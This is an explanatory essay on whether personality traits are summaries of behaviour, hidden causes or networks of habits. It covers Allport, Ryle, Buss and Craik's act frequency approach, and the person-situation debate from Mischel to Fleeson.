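# Personality traits as descriptions, causes or networks, and what the dispute means for ascribing character

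## What is a personality trait, and what is disputed about it?

A personality trait is a relatively lasting tendency to act, think and feel in a certain way, and it varies from person to person. Talkativeness, tidiness and a quick temper are examples. Traits contrast with passing states, such as a bad mood; Wilt and Revelle, who study extraversion, liken personality to climate and emotion to weather. Most personality research today uses traits, and psychologists agree on much about them, including how to measure them and, roughly, which broad ones are worth measuring, but they disagree about what a trait is.

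Suppose Alice likes parties, talks to strangers and has many friends. People who know her call her extraverted. Saying that someone has a trait is called trait ascription. Anyone who has watched Alice for a while already knows how she behaves, which raises the question of what the word "extraverted" adds.

On the descriptive view, the trait word only sums up Alice's conduct, much as "a wet April" sums up thirty days of rainfall without naming what caused the rain. A well-known version is the act frequency approach, which measures a trait by counting a person's characteristic acts.

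Other psychologists think the word "extraversion" names something in Alice that produces all three habits. On this view, her party-going, small talk and friendships go together because they have a common cause, as a cough, a fever and aching limbs may all come from one infection. The recent paper *Conceptual and methodological issues* in the study of personality and culture holds that traits are real and exist outside the minds of the people who judge them, but that researchers can only infer them from behaviour and experience. Extraversion is then a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern of people's answers or acts. This position can be called latent-variable realism.

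The network model explains traits without the hidden cause. In *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) proposed that feelings, thoughts and habits occur together because they depend on one another directly. For example, Alice talks to strangers and befriends some of them, and these friends invite her to parties, where she meets more strangers. "Extraverted" is a label for this whole cluster of feelings, thoughts and habits. The links may also differ between people. In an example from *Network models reveal high-dimensional social inferences in naturalistic settings*, liking people leads one person to parties and another to volunteer work.

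### Summary, disposition, cause

Suppose Alice spends a winter alone at a remote weather station, where she goes to no parties and meets no strangers. "Extraverted" is false as a summary of her behavior that winter. Most of her friends would still call her extraverted, because they expect her to start chatting to the pilot when the supply plane lands. They are describing a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do.

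A cause is a further fact about Alice, perhaps about her brain, that makes her chat to the pilot. Her friends can be quite sure of the disposition and have no idea of its cause. Writers who treat traits as descriptions sometimes mean the record of past acts and sometimes the disposition. An objection that refutes the first view, such as the winter at the weather station, may not affect the second.

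Standard definitions do not settle whether a trait is a description, a cause or a network. *You never narc alone!*, a paper on narcissism, adopts an earlier definition of a trait as any "relatively enduring way in which one individual differs from another", which is compatible with all three positions. The textbook definition in *A methodology for creating and validating psychological stories* describes a lasting characteristic that "reveals itself" in a pattern of behaviour, which already suggests that something lies behind the behaviour.

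### How researchers arrived at the Big Five

Researchers mostly measure traits with questionnaires. An item is one question or statement, for example "I like to go to parties", and the respondent rates how well it fits, often from 1 to 5. The trait score is usually the average of these ratings. If Alice answers the three items about parties, strangers and friends with 5, 4 and 5, her score is about 4.7. Researchers also ask friends and relatives to rate the person, or study the person's use of language. According to the review *Personality Genomics*, these methods tend to give results similar to self-report.

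The next step is to see which answers go together, using correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 they rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 there is no such relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. *Concepts of Trait and Personality* (Allport, 1927) describes how a researcher named Dowd tested the common belief that some people are quick and others slow. Dowd gave sixth-grade children a set of simple speed tests. The correlations between tests ranged from .136 to .870, but most were near the bottom of that range, and only tests of very similar content correlated highly. A child who was quick at one task was often only slightly more likely to be quick at the next, so quickness did not look like much of a trait.

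Ratings of personality do better. People who are anxious also tend to be fearful and depressed, and organized people tend to be hardworking.

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few dimensions that account for many correlations. For example, six items, the three about Alice's sociability and three about order (keeping a tidy desk, finishing work on time, planning ahead), have fifteen correlations, one for each pair. Suppose that, across a large group of people, items within each set correlate at about 0.5 and items from different sets correlate at near zero. The analysis gives each item a loading, a number for how closely the item goes with a dimension. In the simplest case, two items on the same dimension should correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Two dimensions and six loadings therefore reproduce all fifteen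 correlations. The researcher looks at which items load on each dimension and names it, perhaps "extraversion" or "conscientiousness". All three camps can accept this compact account of the correlations, but they disagree about whether anything inside a person corresponds to the dimension.

The Big Five, the best-known product of this method, have two origins. One is the dictionary, on the hypothesis that ordinary language reflects the differences between people that matter most. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched the 1925 edition of Webster's and found 17,953 words for distinctive personal behaviour, about 4½ percent of the English vocabulary, according to Bay Path University's *Allport*. Raymond Cattell then applied factor analysis to people's ratings of their peers and identified 16 factors. Over the following three decades several teams tried to replicate his work with other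 materials, including self-descriptions and lists of adjectives. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* reports that these attempts agreed on five factors. The other origin is standardized questionnaires, whose items first yielded three dimensions and later two more. The review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* gives this double origin as one reason why the same factor still goes by different names.

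The usual names are:

| Dimension | What a high scorer tends to be like |
|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, interested in ideas |
| Conscientiousness | orderly, responsible, dependable |
| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, energetic |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, cooperative, trustful |
| Neuroticism | anxious, easily upset (the opposite pole is often called emotional stability) |

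"Big" refers to breadth, because each dimension covers narrower characteristics, or facets. For example, one widely used questionnaire divides agreeableness into trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness (*Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*).

The Big Five came from patterns in ratings rather than a theory of how people work, which leaves room for doubt about their standing even among people who use them every day. A rival scheme called HEXACO has six factors. It puts honesty and humility together in a broad factor of their own, whereas in the Big Five honesty is a marginal quality somewhere between agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms* collects similar remarks by several personality scientists, one of whom thinks any choice between three, five or six broad domains will always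 be arbitrary. If the number of dimensions depends partly on the analyst, it is harder to believe that each one is a separate thing in the head, but they can still be used to describe personality.

### Differences among people and changes in one person

Researchers obtained these correlations by comparing people with one another, so the Big Five rest on between-person claims, which are about differences among people. Within-person claims are about how one person varies over time, and one kind of claim can be true without the other. Suppose a survey finds that people who go to more parties report having more energy, which is a between-person finding. Alice may still have less energy in the weeks when she goes to more parties.

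One common way of thinking about trait scores connects the two levels. *You never narc alone!* describes a person's trait level as the set-point around which states, such as how outgoing they are on a given day, vary. On this view, Alice and her shy friend Bob both have lively and quiet days, but their days centre on different levels of outgoingness. But Alice's set-point is only a fact about the distribution of her days. Something might hold her there, or it might just be the average her habits happen to produce.

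### Allport's claim that traits are real

The modern form of the dispute starts with Gordon Allport, the American psychologist who had counted the trait words. He was arguing against people who thought traits were a manner of speaking. His 1927 review mentioned Symonds, who regarded traits as dangerous fictions, and Perrin and Klein, who thought a trait was a socially significant habit tied to a particular stimulus. Allport accepted that behaviour always depends partly on the situation, but he insisted that something general in the person also steers it, and that psychologists could recognise it by its effects: "A trait is known not by its cause, but by what it causes."

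Ten years later, in *Personality: A Psychological Interpretation*, he went further and defined a trait as a "neuropsychic system", peculiar to the individual, with the capacity to make many stimuli equivalent for that person and to start and guide consistent forms of behaviour. Equivalence is central to the theory. For Alice, a queue, a train compartment and a wedding reception full of cousins she doesn't know are all chances to talk, so she responds to them in similar ways. In Bay Path University's example, a paranoid person hears a friendly hello and wonders what the speaker is really up to. In both cases the trait shapes how the person interprets the situation before it shapes what the person does. Allport wrote that personality "is something and does something"; it underlies conduct and is not the same as conduct.

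Allport was a realist about traits, but *If Gordon Allport was right* presents him as rejecting the idea of a fixed personality. On its account, he thought that people act out of contrary tendencies in different circumstances, and that a highly structured situation influences behaviour more than traits do. Alice, for example, can sit silently through a funeral and still be extraverted.

Allport also held that, strictly, no two people have exactly the same trait. People in one culture develop comparable ways of coping, so it makes sense to speak of common traits, but a measure of a common trait can only approximate the trait in each individual. So one can agree with Allport that some real structure in Alice guides her conduct and still doubt that extraversion, a dimension derived from comparing thousands of people, is that structure or any part of it.

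Both claims still have defenders and opponents. *Global Traits*, which explicitly continues Allport's approach, defends broad traits as legitimate but incomplete explanations of behaviour. Wood and Hensler, in *How a Functionalist Understanding of Behavior Can Explain Trait Variation and Covariation*, reject the second claim. They argue that a factor such as extraversion, which is inferred from how sociability and assertiveness vary together, does not cause behaviour.

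### What turns on the answer

The dispute first affects what a trait word can explain. Alice strikes up a conversation with the man beside her on the train, and a friend explains that she is extraverted. If the word only sums up her conduct, the friend has said that Alice often does this sort of thing. This tells us that the man need not have been unusually charming, but it gives no cause. Treating extraversion as a cause faces two objections, both set out in *On Personality Dimensions and Disorders* (2025), a chapter of *Conceptualizing Personality Disorder*. One is reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. The other is circular explanation, which means inferring the trait from the conduct and then using the trait to explain the same conduct. The chapter concludes that traits may help to pick out differences within a population but cannot, as a matter of logic, explain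 disorders of personality. To avoid circularity, a realist needs evidence for the cause that is independent of the conduct it is meant to explain, which is one reason for the interest in genes and the brain.

The answer also affects what to expect when people try to change. Suppose Bob wants to be more outgoing, and a coach gets him to accept every invitation for six months. On the descriptive view, if he keeps this up for long enough he has become more extraverted, and there is no further question about whether he really has. If a hidden cause lies behind such habits, the coaching may have changed the habits without changing the cause, and Bob might well slide back once the coaching ends. On the network model, one new habit can also strengthen others. Accepting invitations could bring Bob friends, who invite him to more things, so that the cluster of habits sustains itself.

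These views also disagree about when two beings share a character. Beth goes to as many parties as Alice, talks to as many strangers and has as many friends. But she goes out because she dreads an evening alone, and she learned her small talk in a sales job. If "extraverted" sums up conduct, the two women are equally extraverted, and so in principle is anything else that behaves as they do, including a language model. If it names a cause, the answer depends on what produces the behaviour, and Allport's 1937 wording would rule out anything without a nervous system. On the network model, the answer depends on how the habits are connected. Beth could lose her dread of empty evenings, stop going to parties and still chat to strangers at work, whereas if Alice stopped going to parties, she would probably stop talking to strangers too.

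## Are traits only summaries of what people have done?

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire gave the clearest statement of the descriptive view in a short 1953 paper, "Dispositions", which psychologists later drew on. He argued that a speaker who calls a man generous claims that "generous" is "so far the right word to summarize the general trend" of the man's conduct and calculations (quoted in Buss and Craik, 1983, *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*). To back up the claim, the speaker must have followed the man's life for some time and seen him act generously. One stingy afternoon does not refute it, since people sometimes act out of character. If two friends disagree about whether he is generous, they can only weigh the generous incidents against the mean ones.

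The view is attractive because a biographer can establish from letters and account books that a long-dead man was generous, and she doesn't need a theory of his brain or any predictions to do it. Hampshire allowed, however, that calling a living man generous normally implies that his character has not changed.

Gilbert Ryle had taken a different view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), comparing traits with properties such as brittleness and solubility. Calling a lump of sugar soluble means that it would dissolve if put in water at any time or place, which can be true even if it is never put in water. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (Alvarez, 2015) explains that Ryle saw such statements as "inference tickets". Someone who knows that a pane of glass is brittle may infer what a stone would do to it, work out what probably happened if she finds it in pieces, and move it somewhere safer.

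Ryle knew that character traits appear in more varied ways than the solubility of sugar does. He remarked that Jane Austen had to show her heroine's pride in a thousand different situations because no single reaction amounts to it. Even so, on his account a reader who understands that pride can say something about how the heroine would behave in scenes Austen never wrote, whereas on Hampshire's account the reader has only the scenes in the book.

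Neither philosopher thought that a trait was a hidden thing inside the person. Ryle denied that having a disposition means being in any particular state. Philosophers have since found a problem with his own account. A glass packed in thick foam is still brittle, though it would survive a blow, so "brittle" cannot just mean "would break if struck". Alvarez reports a consensus that the simple if-then analysis fails, though philosophers still try to repair it with more complicated conditions.

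### Counting acts

Buss and Craik turned Hampshire's idea into a way of measuring people called the act frequency approach. In their version, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary has performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with the norm for such acts. To apply it, they needed to know which acts count as arrogant, dominant or aloof.

Buss and Craik began by asking students to think of the three most dominant women and the three most dominant men they knew, and to write down five things each group had done that showed dominance. They did the same for five other dispositions: agreeable, aloof, gregarious, quarrelsome and submissive. Many students wrote adjectives ("stubborn") or generalities ("always issuing orders") instead of specific acts. The researchers removed these, along with duplicates and anything too vague to observe, and ended up with 100 acts for each disposition.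 For aloofness, the students supplied only 89 usable acts, so a panel of experts added the other 11.

Next, panels of judges rated from 1 to 7 how good an example of the disposition each act was. The instructions compared this to colour, where an orange-red is still red but a poorer example than a true red. The judges rated "I forbade her to leave the room" among the most typical acts of dominance and "I walked ahead of everybody else" among the least typical.

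The panels' average ratings were mostly very reliable. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a second panel of the same size should reproduce the averages. It was between .95 and .97 for five of the dispositions and .77 for agreeableness. Individual judges agreed with one another far less. The average correlation between two judges was .12 for agreeable acts, .20 for dominant ones, and no higher than .44 for any disposition.

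These two sets of figures are compatible because averaging cancels out judges' individual quirks, so a large enough panel can give a reliable average even when any two of its members barely agree. If *k* judges correlate with one another at *r* on average, a standard formula gives the reliability of their average as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For dominance, with 79 judges and *r* = .20, that is 15.8 / 16.6, or .95.

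Buss and Craik thought the panel was the right authority, since trait words belong to a culture and one person's misreading of a word should not count. They admitted that they did not know how much agreement between single judges the method requires. The judges had a hard task, because every act on the list had already been put forward as an example of the disposition. But the low agreement figures matter for the descriptive view in everyday life, where there is no panel. If two of Mary's colleagues have different ideas of which acts are arrogant, they are summing up different records when they call her arrogant.

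The last step is to count each person's dominant acts. Ideally, an observer would follow two people for a week, and the one who performed more of these acts would be the more dominant. In practice, the researchers gave people the list and asked which acts they had performed and how often.

The first study, *The frequency concept of disposition* (Buss and Craik, 1980), compared such lists with questionnaires that measure dominance. Scores on one questionnaire had an average correlation of only .20 with whether a student had ever performed a given act. They correlated more strongly with how many of the 25 most typical acts a student had performed, at .67 for men and .47 for women. For the 25 least typical acts, the correlations were .33 and .26. Apparently the acts that the panel judged more typical of dominance were also more closely related to dominance scores. The samples were small (40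 men and 43 women), and both measures came from the same students.

People who report many dominant acts do not always report few submissive ones, and totals for most categories of acts rise together. This may be partly because some people tend to answer yes, and partly because some people do more of everything. Botwin and Buss (1989), in *Structure of Act-Report Data*, found evidence for the second explanation when they asked 59 dating couples to report on their own and each other's acts. The total number of acts that people reported for themselves correlated at .41 with the total their partners reported for them. When Botwin and Buss removed this overall activity level from the data, the counts fell into something very close to the Big Five. This supports the descriptive view, because it suggests that the five dimensions can be recovered from reports of specific acts, without asking anyone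 to rate a trait. But differences in overall activity also make a raw count a poor summary of character, since a busy person would come out as dominant, submissive, kind and quarrelsome all at once. Buss and Craik had themselves suggested correcting for this by asking what share of a person's acts falls under each heading.

### The brittle glass and the dominant person

Buss and Craik accepted that on their view a trait explains nothing. They made the point by setting a person beside a piece of glass:

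| | Glass | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | brittleness | dominance |
| How it shows | shattering | taking charge after the accident |
| What causes this | molecular structure | genes, social roles |

Buss and Craik treated a trait such as dominance as a summary of conduct. When a woman takes charge after a road accident, her genes or the role she is used to playing may explain it, but "because she is dominant" does not. Following a phrase of the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, they spoke of the "powerlessness of dispositions". They wanted psychologists to find the regularities in people's conduct first, and then, as a separate job, to look for their causes. Since they don't use traits to explain conduct, they avoid the charge of circular explanation.

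Not everyone who uses the glass comparison draws this conclusion. Some philosophers identify the disposition with its cause, so that brittleness is a kind of molecular bonding. Ryle took a middle position. He thought there were two kinds of answer to the question of why the glass broke. "A stone hit it" names the event that caused the break, while "It was brittle" explains the break without naming an event, by bringing it under a general rule about what that glass does when something hits it. According to Alvarez, Ryle and his later opponent Donald Davidson were closer than they seem, since both thought that a full account needs a triggering event. They disagreed about whether the disposition was a state of the thing that helped cause the result.

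Ryle's middle position requires accepting his idea of a disposition. If "brittle" merely recorded that the glass had broken in the past, it would not explain why the glass broke today. Buss and Craik's denial that traits explain behavior is therefore strongest when "dominant" is purely a record of past acts. The glass is an awkward comparison for such a record, because a pane is brittle before it has ever broken.

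### Memory, context and motive

In 1989 the personality psychologist Jack Block published a critique of Buss and Craik's whole programme. He objected that they had promised to study what people do, but their questionnaires recorded what people remembered doing and were not very different from the ones they hoped to improve on. He also complained that the lists of acts ignored the context of each act and what it meant to the person performing it.

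Botwin and Buss replied to the first complaint in a footnote, saying that nearly all the act frequency studies of the previous seven years had used two sources of reports and so did not rely on self-reports alone. In their own study, partners' reports correlated with self-reports at .43 on average across 22 categories, from .14 for acts showing a sense of security to .64 for acts of emotional instability. Using partners' reports gives some protection against people who flatter themselves, but little against errors of memory, since the partners were also recalling three months of ordinary life. Two people who have dated for half a year or more may also share a view of each other that affects what both remember.

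Buss and Craik had partly answered Block's objection about context before he made it. They included some context in their descriptions of acts, so that showing little emotion counts as aloof when you meet an old friend at the airport but not at a formal ceremony. They then counted every act equally, whatever had caused it. By this method, an elderly executive and a young bus driver who performed the same number of dominant acts over the same period were equally dominant, even if the executive gave orders all day because his job required it. His count will fall sharply when he retires, but it seems odd to say that his character will have changed as much. To deal with this, Buss and Craik proposed separate counts for different situations, such as work and home. They wrote that with enough detail about which situations bring out which acts, a trait might change from a summary in Hampshire's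 sense to a hypothetical claim in Ryle's.

The German psychologists Angleitner and Demtröder (1988), in *Acts and dispositions*, repeated the research with the 600 acts in translation and 213 adults. Most of the findings held up, including that the most typical acts correlate slightly better with other measures of a trait than the rest do. But many acts turned out to be highly typical of more than one disposition. Buss and Craik had expected categories to overlap only where examples were poor, so that a poor example of dominance might also be an example of another trait. Overlap among the best examples is more damaging, because if one act is a model case of two traits, somebody has to decide which trait's tally it goes into and can't do so from the act alone.

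The philosopher William Alston raised the question of motive in 1975, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*. He divided the concepts we use to describe personality into two kinds. Sociability, cooperativeness and domineeringness are frequency dispositions. A sociable person, for example, takes many of the chances they get for company. Needs, desires, beliefs and abilities are purposive-cognitive concepts, which get their meaning from a theory of how people pursue what they want in light of what they believe.

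Alston distinguishes sociability from a need for company by testing whether a sentence contradicts itself. "He is very sociable but rarely takes up a chance for company" is a contradiction, whereas "He has a strong need for company but rarely does anything about it" is not, since he may be afraid of rejection. Similarly, a man may be a crack pistol shot who never shoots because he has no pistol.

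Desires and beliefs can also explain why someone has a trait. Two men may dominate conversations equally often, one because he wants reassurance of his own worth and the other because he dreads what will happen if someone else is in control. Alston was convinced that desires and beliefs are more basic facts about a person than traits, but said he could not defend this in the paper.

Buss and Craik were already aware of this argument in 1980. They thought it explained why some of their expert judges had found the rating task so difficult, since to someone who thinks in terms of needs, one act can express several. In 1983 they suggested that the two approaches might be incommensurate, meaning that they share no common measure. They imagined a person who performs many dominant acts out of fear of failing in a job, with little need for dominance, and another who performs few because a strong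 need for dominance is outweighed by a stronger fear of rejection. The act frequency approach calls the first person dominant. Buss and Craik left open how the two accounts fit together.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives less support to the idea that ordinary trait words work this way. A candidate who gives large sums to charity, but only before elections, would score highly on a count of generous acts, yet most people would hesitate to call the candidate generous. Hampshire's phrase was "conduct and calculations", so he could take the candidate's reasons into account, which an observer with a list of acts cannot easily do.

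### Brave, but never in danger

Nora has never been in danger. Is she brave? Buss and Craik's count of brave acts gives her zero, the same as a coward who has never been in danger. A rate per opportunity, which is closer to Alston's idea, is undefined for her because she has had no opportunities. Only Ryle's kind of claim applies to her: she is brave if she would face danger when she had good reason to.

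Defenders of the summary view can answer that nobody is entitled to call Nora brave yet. This reply has some force, and Alvarez offers a stronger version, on which acting from generosity on enough occasions is part of being a generous person, not just our evidence for it. Ryle himself said that nobody could have the habit of smoking without sometimes smoking a cigarette. An untested person can be brave if bravery is like brittleness, but not if it is like smoking.

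Suppose that Nora and Tom, who have never been in danger before, are at work when their office catches fire. Nora goes back for a colleague, while Tom runs for the stairs. Most people would say that Nora turned out to be brave, which suggests that something was already true of her and not of Tom. One fire is weak evidence of what that was, since she may only have known the building better. But if there was such a difference, it existed before either had done anything to show it.

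Fire services have to make this judgement about recruits who have never been near a fire. They can put recruits through drills in smoke-filled rooms and record who hesitates, and they care about that record because it suggests how the recruits would act in a real fire.

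## Is behaviour consistent enough for traits to exist?

A fire service that watches recruits in smoke-filled rooms assumes that those who stay calm there will also stay calm in a burning house. All three accounts of traits need this kind of regularity. If what Alice did on one occasion gave no clue to what she would do on another, a summary of her past conduct would not help anyone predict her behaviour, and there would be no lasting pattern for a hidden cause or a web of habits to produce. In 1968 the American psychologist Walter Mischel argued that social behaviour has much less of this regularity than trait theories assume. Personality psychologists spent more than two decades arguing about his claim, in what they call the person-situation debate, over whether the person or the situation has more influence on what people do.

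### Cheating on one test and not on another

Mischel's best-known evidence came from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, they secretly copied the children's written answers, then returned the papers with an answer key and asked the children to mark their own work. The copies showed which children had changed their answers. Other tests took place in games, in athletic contests and at home. A child who cheated on one test was only somewhat more likely than other children to cheat on a test of a different kind. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is less a general trait than a collection of habits, each tied to a particular situation.

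Mischel reviewed this work along with later studies. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4 between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, quotes his verdict that, with the possible exception of intelligence, "highly generalized behavior consistencies have not been demonstrated". He thought this made the idea of traits as broad dispositions untenable. Four decades later, Mischel wrote that researchers had been searching in the wrong places. They had assumed that a stable personality would appear as a stable rank order, with the most conscientious child in one setting also the most conscientious in the next.

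### What a correlation of .30 means

The correlation between people's behaviour in two situations measures how well they keep their positions relative to one another. Krahé calls this relative consistency, as opposed to absolute consistency, which would require a person to behave the same way everywhere. If twenty colleagues each talk exactly a tenth as much at a seminar as at a party, they have all changed their behaviour a great deal, but the correlation is 1.

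When the correlation between how much people talk at a party and at a seminar is .30, their ranking by talkativeness changes a lot between the two. If amounts of talk follow a bell curve, the colleague who talked more at the party will also talk more at the seminar in about 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Writers disagree about whether the most talkative person in one situation will probably be the most talkative in another. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a W. W. Norton personality textbook, holds that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Fleeson thinks the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. He is right if the comparison is between one party and one seminar and the correlation is what Mischel found.

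The textbook's main reply to Mischel is that even a correlation of .40 is not small. By its calculation, a trait score with that correlation would predict behaviour correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is enough to save money for an employer choosing whom to put through an expensive training course. The 70 percent figure suits cases where the score is either high or low and the trainee either succeeds or fails. For things that vary continuously, such as talkativeness, about 63 percent is a better estimate.

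Weak correlations between traits and behaviour are not evidence that situations are powerful, although some of Mischel's followers inferred from them that situations must matter more. David Funder and Daniel Ozer expressed the effects of situations in several classic social psychology experiments as correlations. The number of bystanders correlated at −.38 with whether people helped someone in trouble. The isolation of the victim correlated at .42 with obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an authority figure told people to give someone electric shocks. A later review of social psychology put the typical effect of a situation at .21. These figures do not show that people are consistent, and the size of an experimental effect depends partly on how sharply the experimenter made the situations differ.

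### Averaging over many days

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is too small a sample of a person. What Alice does on one day depends on whom she meets, how she slept and whether her train was late. Over many days these chance influences tend to cancel out.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which gave the reliability of Buss and Craik's panels, also gives the size of this improvement, with days in place of judges. If behaviour on single days correlates at .20, averages over two sets of 14 days should correlate at 2.8 / 3.6, or about .78.

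| Days in each average | Expected correlation between two such averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 2 | .33 |
| 7 | .64 |
| 14 | .78 |
| 28 | .88 |

Differences in people's sociability on a given day have a steady part, which belongs to the person, and a part that belongs to the day. A correlation of .20 between days means that the steady part makes up 20 percent of the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread, and the day's part makes up the other 80 percent. Averaging over 14 days leaves the steady part unchanged but divides the day's part by 14, from .80 to about .057. The steady part is then .20 out of .257, or 78 percent of the variance in the averages. The calculation assumes that every pair of days is equally correlated and that chance events on one day do not affect the next.

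Averaging does not make single acts easy to predict. On the same assumptions, a 14-day average correlates with one further day at only about .39. Even a perfect record of many years could not raise the correlation above the square root of .20, or about .45, because four-fifths of the variance in behaviour on any one day is specific to that day. Epstein's arithmetic is therefore compatible with Mischel's low correlations. The textbook's reply is that people choosing a roommate or an employee want to know how someone will act in general. That is usually true, but a fire service also cares about what a recruit will do on one particular night.

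Behaviour can be stable over time without being consistent across situations. Someone may arrive at work on time every Monday and turn up late for dinner every Friday. Mischel accepted that behaviour is fairly stable over time, but he thought people believe in broad traits because they mistake this stability for consistency across situations. Averaging her Monday arrival times over a year would not answer his objection, because it would measure only her punctuality at work.

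In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) had 42 students wear watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students filled in a form about their feelings at that moment, how sociable and active they felt, and what they were doing. The researchers used the 3,512 completed forms to compare each student at work and at leisure, in conversation and alone, and in familiar and novel situations. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but people's averages tended to be both stable over time and consistent across situations. Three-week stability was .79 for pleasant feelings and .81 for unpleasant ones. Correcting for students' habits in using the rating scales hardly changed these figures.

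So averaging can reveal consistency across different kinds of situation too. But the students were mostly reporting feelings, and Diener and Larsen had reason to expect feelings to be more consistent than behaviour, since behaviour that is rewarded in one situation may be punished in another.

### A wide spread around a steady centre

Fleeson's studies show how both sides could be right. Participants typically carry a small electronic device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual their current behaviour is, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each trait, a person's ratings form a distribution that shows how often they acted at each level.

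The distributions were wide. Fleeson reports that a typical person's behaviour varied between occasions as much as their emotions did, and more than average behaviour varied between people. Fleeson and Gallagher found the same across a number of studies, and *How Stable, Really?* (2022) quotes their conclusion that the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". But each person's average hardly changed. Averages from different weeks typically correlated at about .9, which Fleeson ranks among the highest correlations in psychology.

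Researchers often report the share of total variation in such ratings that lies between people, which is roughly the correlation to expect between two moments picked at random. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) cites earlier estimates of .18 to .33 for the Big Five, close to the .20 in the worked example, but its own data from everyday life gave .48 to .58. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, the share was .31 to .55 for behaviours and .54 to .67 for inner experiences, which fits Diener and Larsen's expectation about feelings. These estimates are too far apart to give a single figure for how consistent people are. Weekly averages vary much less between studies, and those of the older adults' experiences correlated at about .93 to .96.

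Most of this work relies on people rating themselves, so a stable average might only reflect a stable self-image. It might also reflect stable circumstances, since a shop assistant talks to strangers every week whatever her character. To address both worries, researchers had 183 observers rate the behaviour of 97 people, who each attended 20 one-hour laboratory sessions. Most of the variation in behaviour was still within each person, but the distributions were again highly consistent, at around .80, and the researchers traced this consistency to the people rather than to their situations.

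People also seem to differ in how much they vary, although this is harder to establish. Someone whose ratings range from 1 to 7 may really be more changeable, or may just tend to choose the ends of the scale. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* discusses earlier findings that the spread of people's ratings of their own mood and personality is related to the spread of their ratings of characters from *The Simpsons*. Some researchers took this as a sign of response style, but according to the paper, another explanation is plausible.

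Fleeson reported in 2004 that defenders of traits had conceded that traits are not very useful for predicting what a person does at a given moment, and that critics had conceded that traits predict a person's average behaviour very well. This is consistent enough for the descriptive view, provided a trait summarises behaviour over weeks rather than an afternoon. The causal and network views still have to explain why each person's average stays stable. In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) treat the distribution of a person's behaviour as only the descriptive part of a trait and look for the mechanisms that produce it.

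### If this situation, then that behaviour

When we average a person's behaviour, we treat every departure from the average as noise. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, thought that much of this variation follows a pattern. They compared averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would learn little about how the weather changes from day to day.

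Their evidence came from a six-week residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. To decide which situations to record, the researchers asked children and staff to describe campers they knew well, and noted qualifications such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They chose five situations: another child teases or threatens the child, another child makes a friendly approach, an adult praises the child, an adult warns the child, and an adult punishes the child with time out.

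The researchers then compared each child's behaviour in a situation with the norm for that situation, so a child who shouted only as much as everyone else when teased would score 0. If children differed only in their overall level of aggression, any remaining pattern across the five situations would be random and would not repeat. One child's pattern clearly did repeat. When an adult gave a warning, this child was more verbally aggressive than the norm by over two standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), but was less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. This child's profiles from two separate sets of observations correlated at .89, and another child's correlated at .49. These two children are illustrations, and with only five situations a high correlation can arise by luck, but Mischel and Shoda report stable profiles as a general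 finding.

Suppose two campers each lose their temper ten times a week, one almost always with children who tease him and the other almost always with adults who tell her what to do. Averaged across situations, they look equally aggressive, but a counsellor trying to prevent outbursts needs to know the difference. Buss and Craik's separate counts for each situation could show it if the situations were divided finely enough. Krahé uses the word coherence for lawful patterns like these, in which a person's behaviour is predictable even though it varies between situations and the person's rank relative to others may change.

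Profiles also change how we should interpret the low correlations. Hartshorne and May compared children's behaviour across settings such as tests and games, which may have meant different things to different children. Mischel and Shoda defined situations by features that matter to the people in them, such as whether an adult or another child is involved. Alston had suggested something similar for trait words, since people are not being uncooperative when they fail to respond to a request they never noticed. A child who cheats only when afraid of failing would look inconsistent to a researcher who recorded the place and the activity but not the fear.

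### The philosophers' version

In the late 1990s the argument spread to moral philosophy, where it threatened theories that put virtues at the centre of ethics. *Virtues, ecological momentary assessment/intervention and smartphone technology* explains that on the traditional conception, which goes back to Aristotle, a virtue is a disposition to act, think and feel in certain ways across all the relevant situations. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind, and that people believe in them because they mistake the effects of situations for signs of character, a tendency psychologists call correspondence bias. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), accepted that people have stable but very narrow traits, such as courage when sailing with friends in rough weather, but denied that the evidence supports broad ones, such as courage in general.

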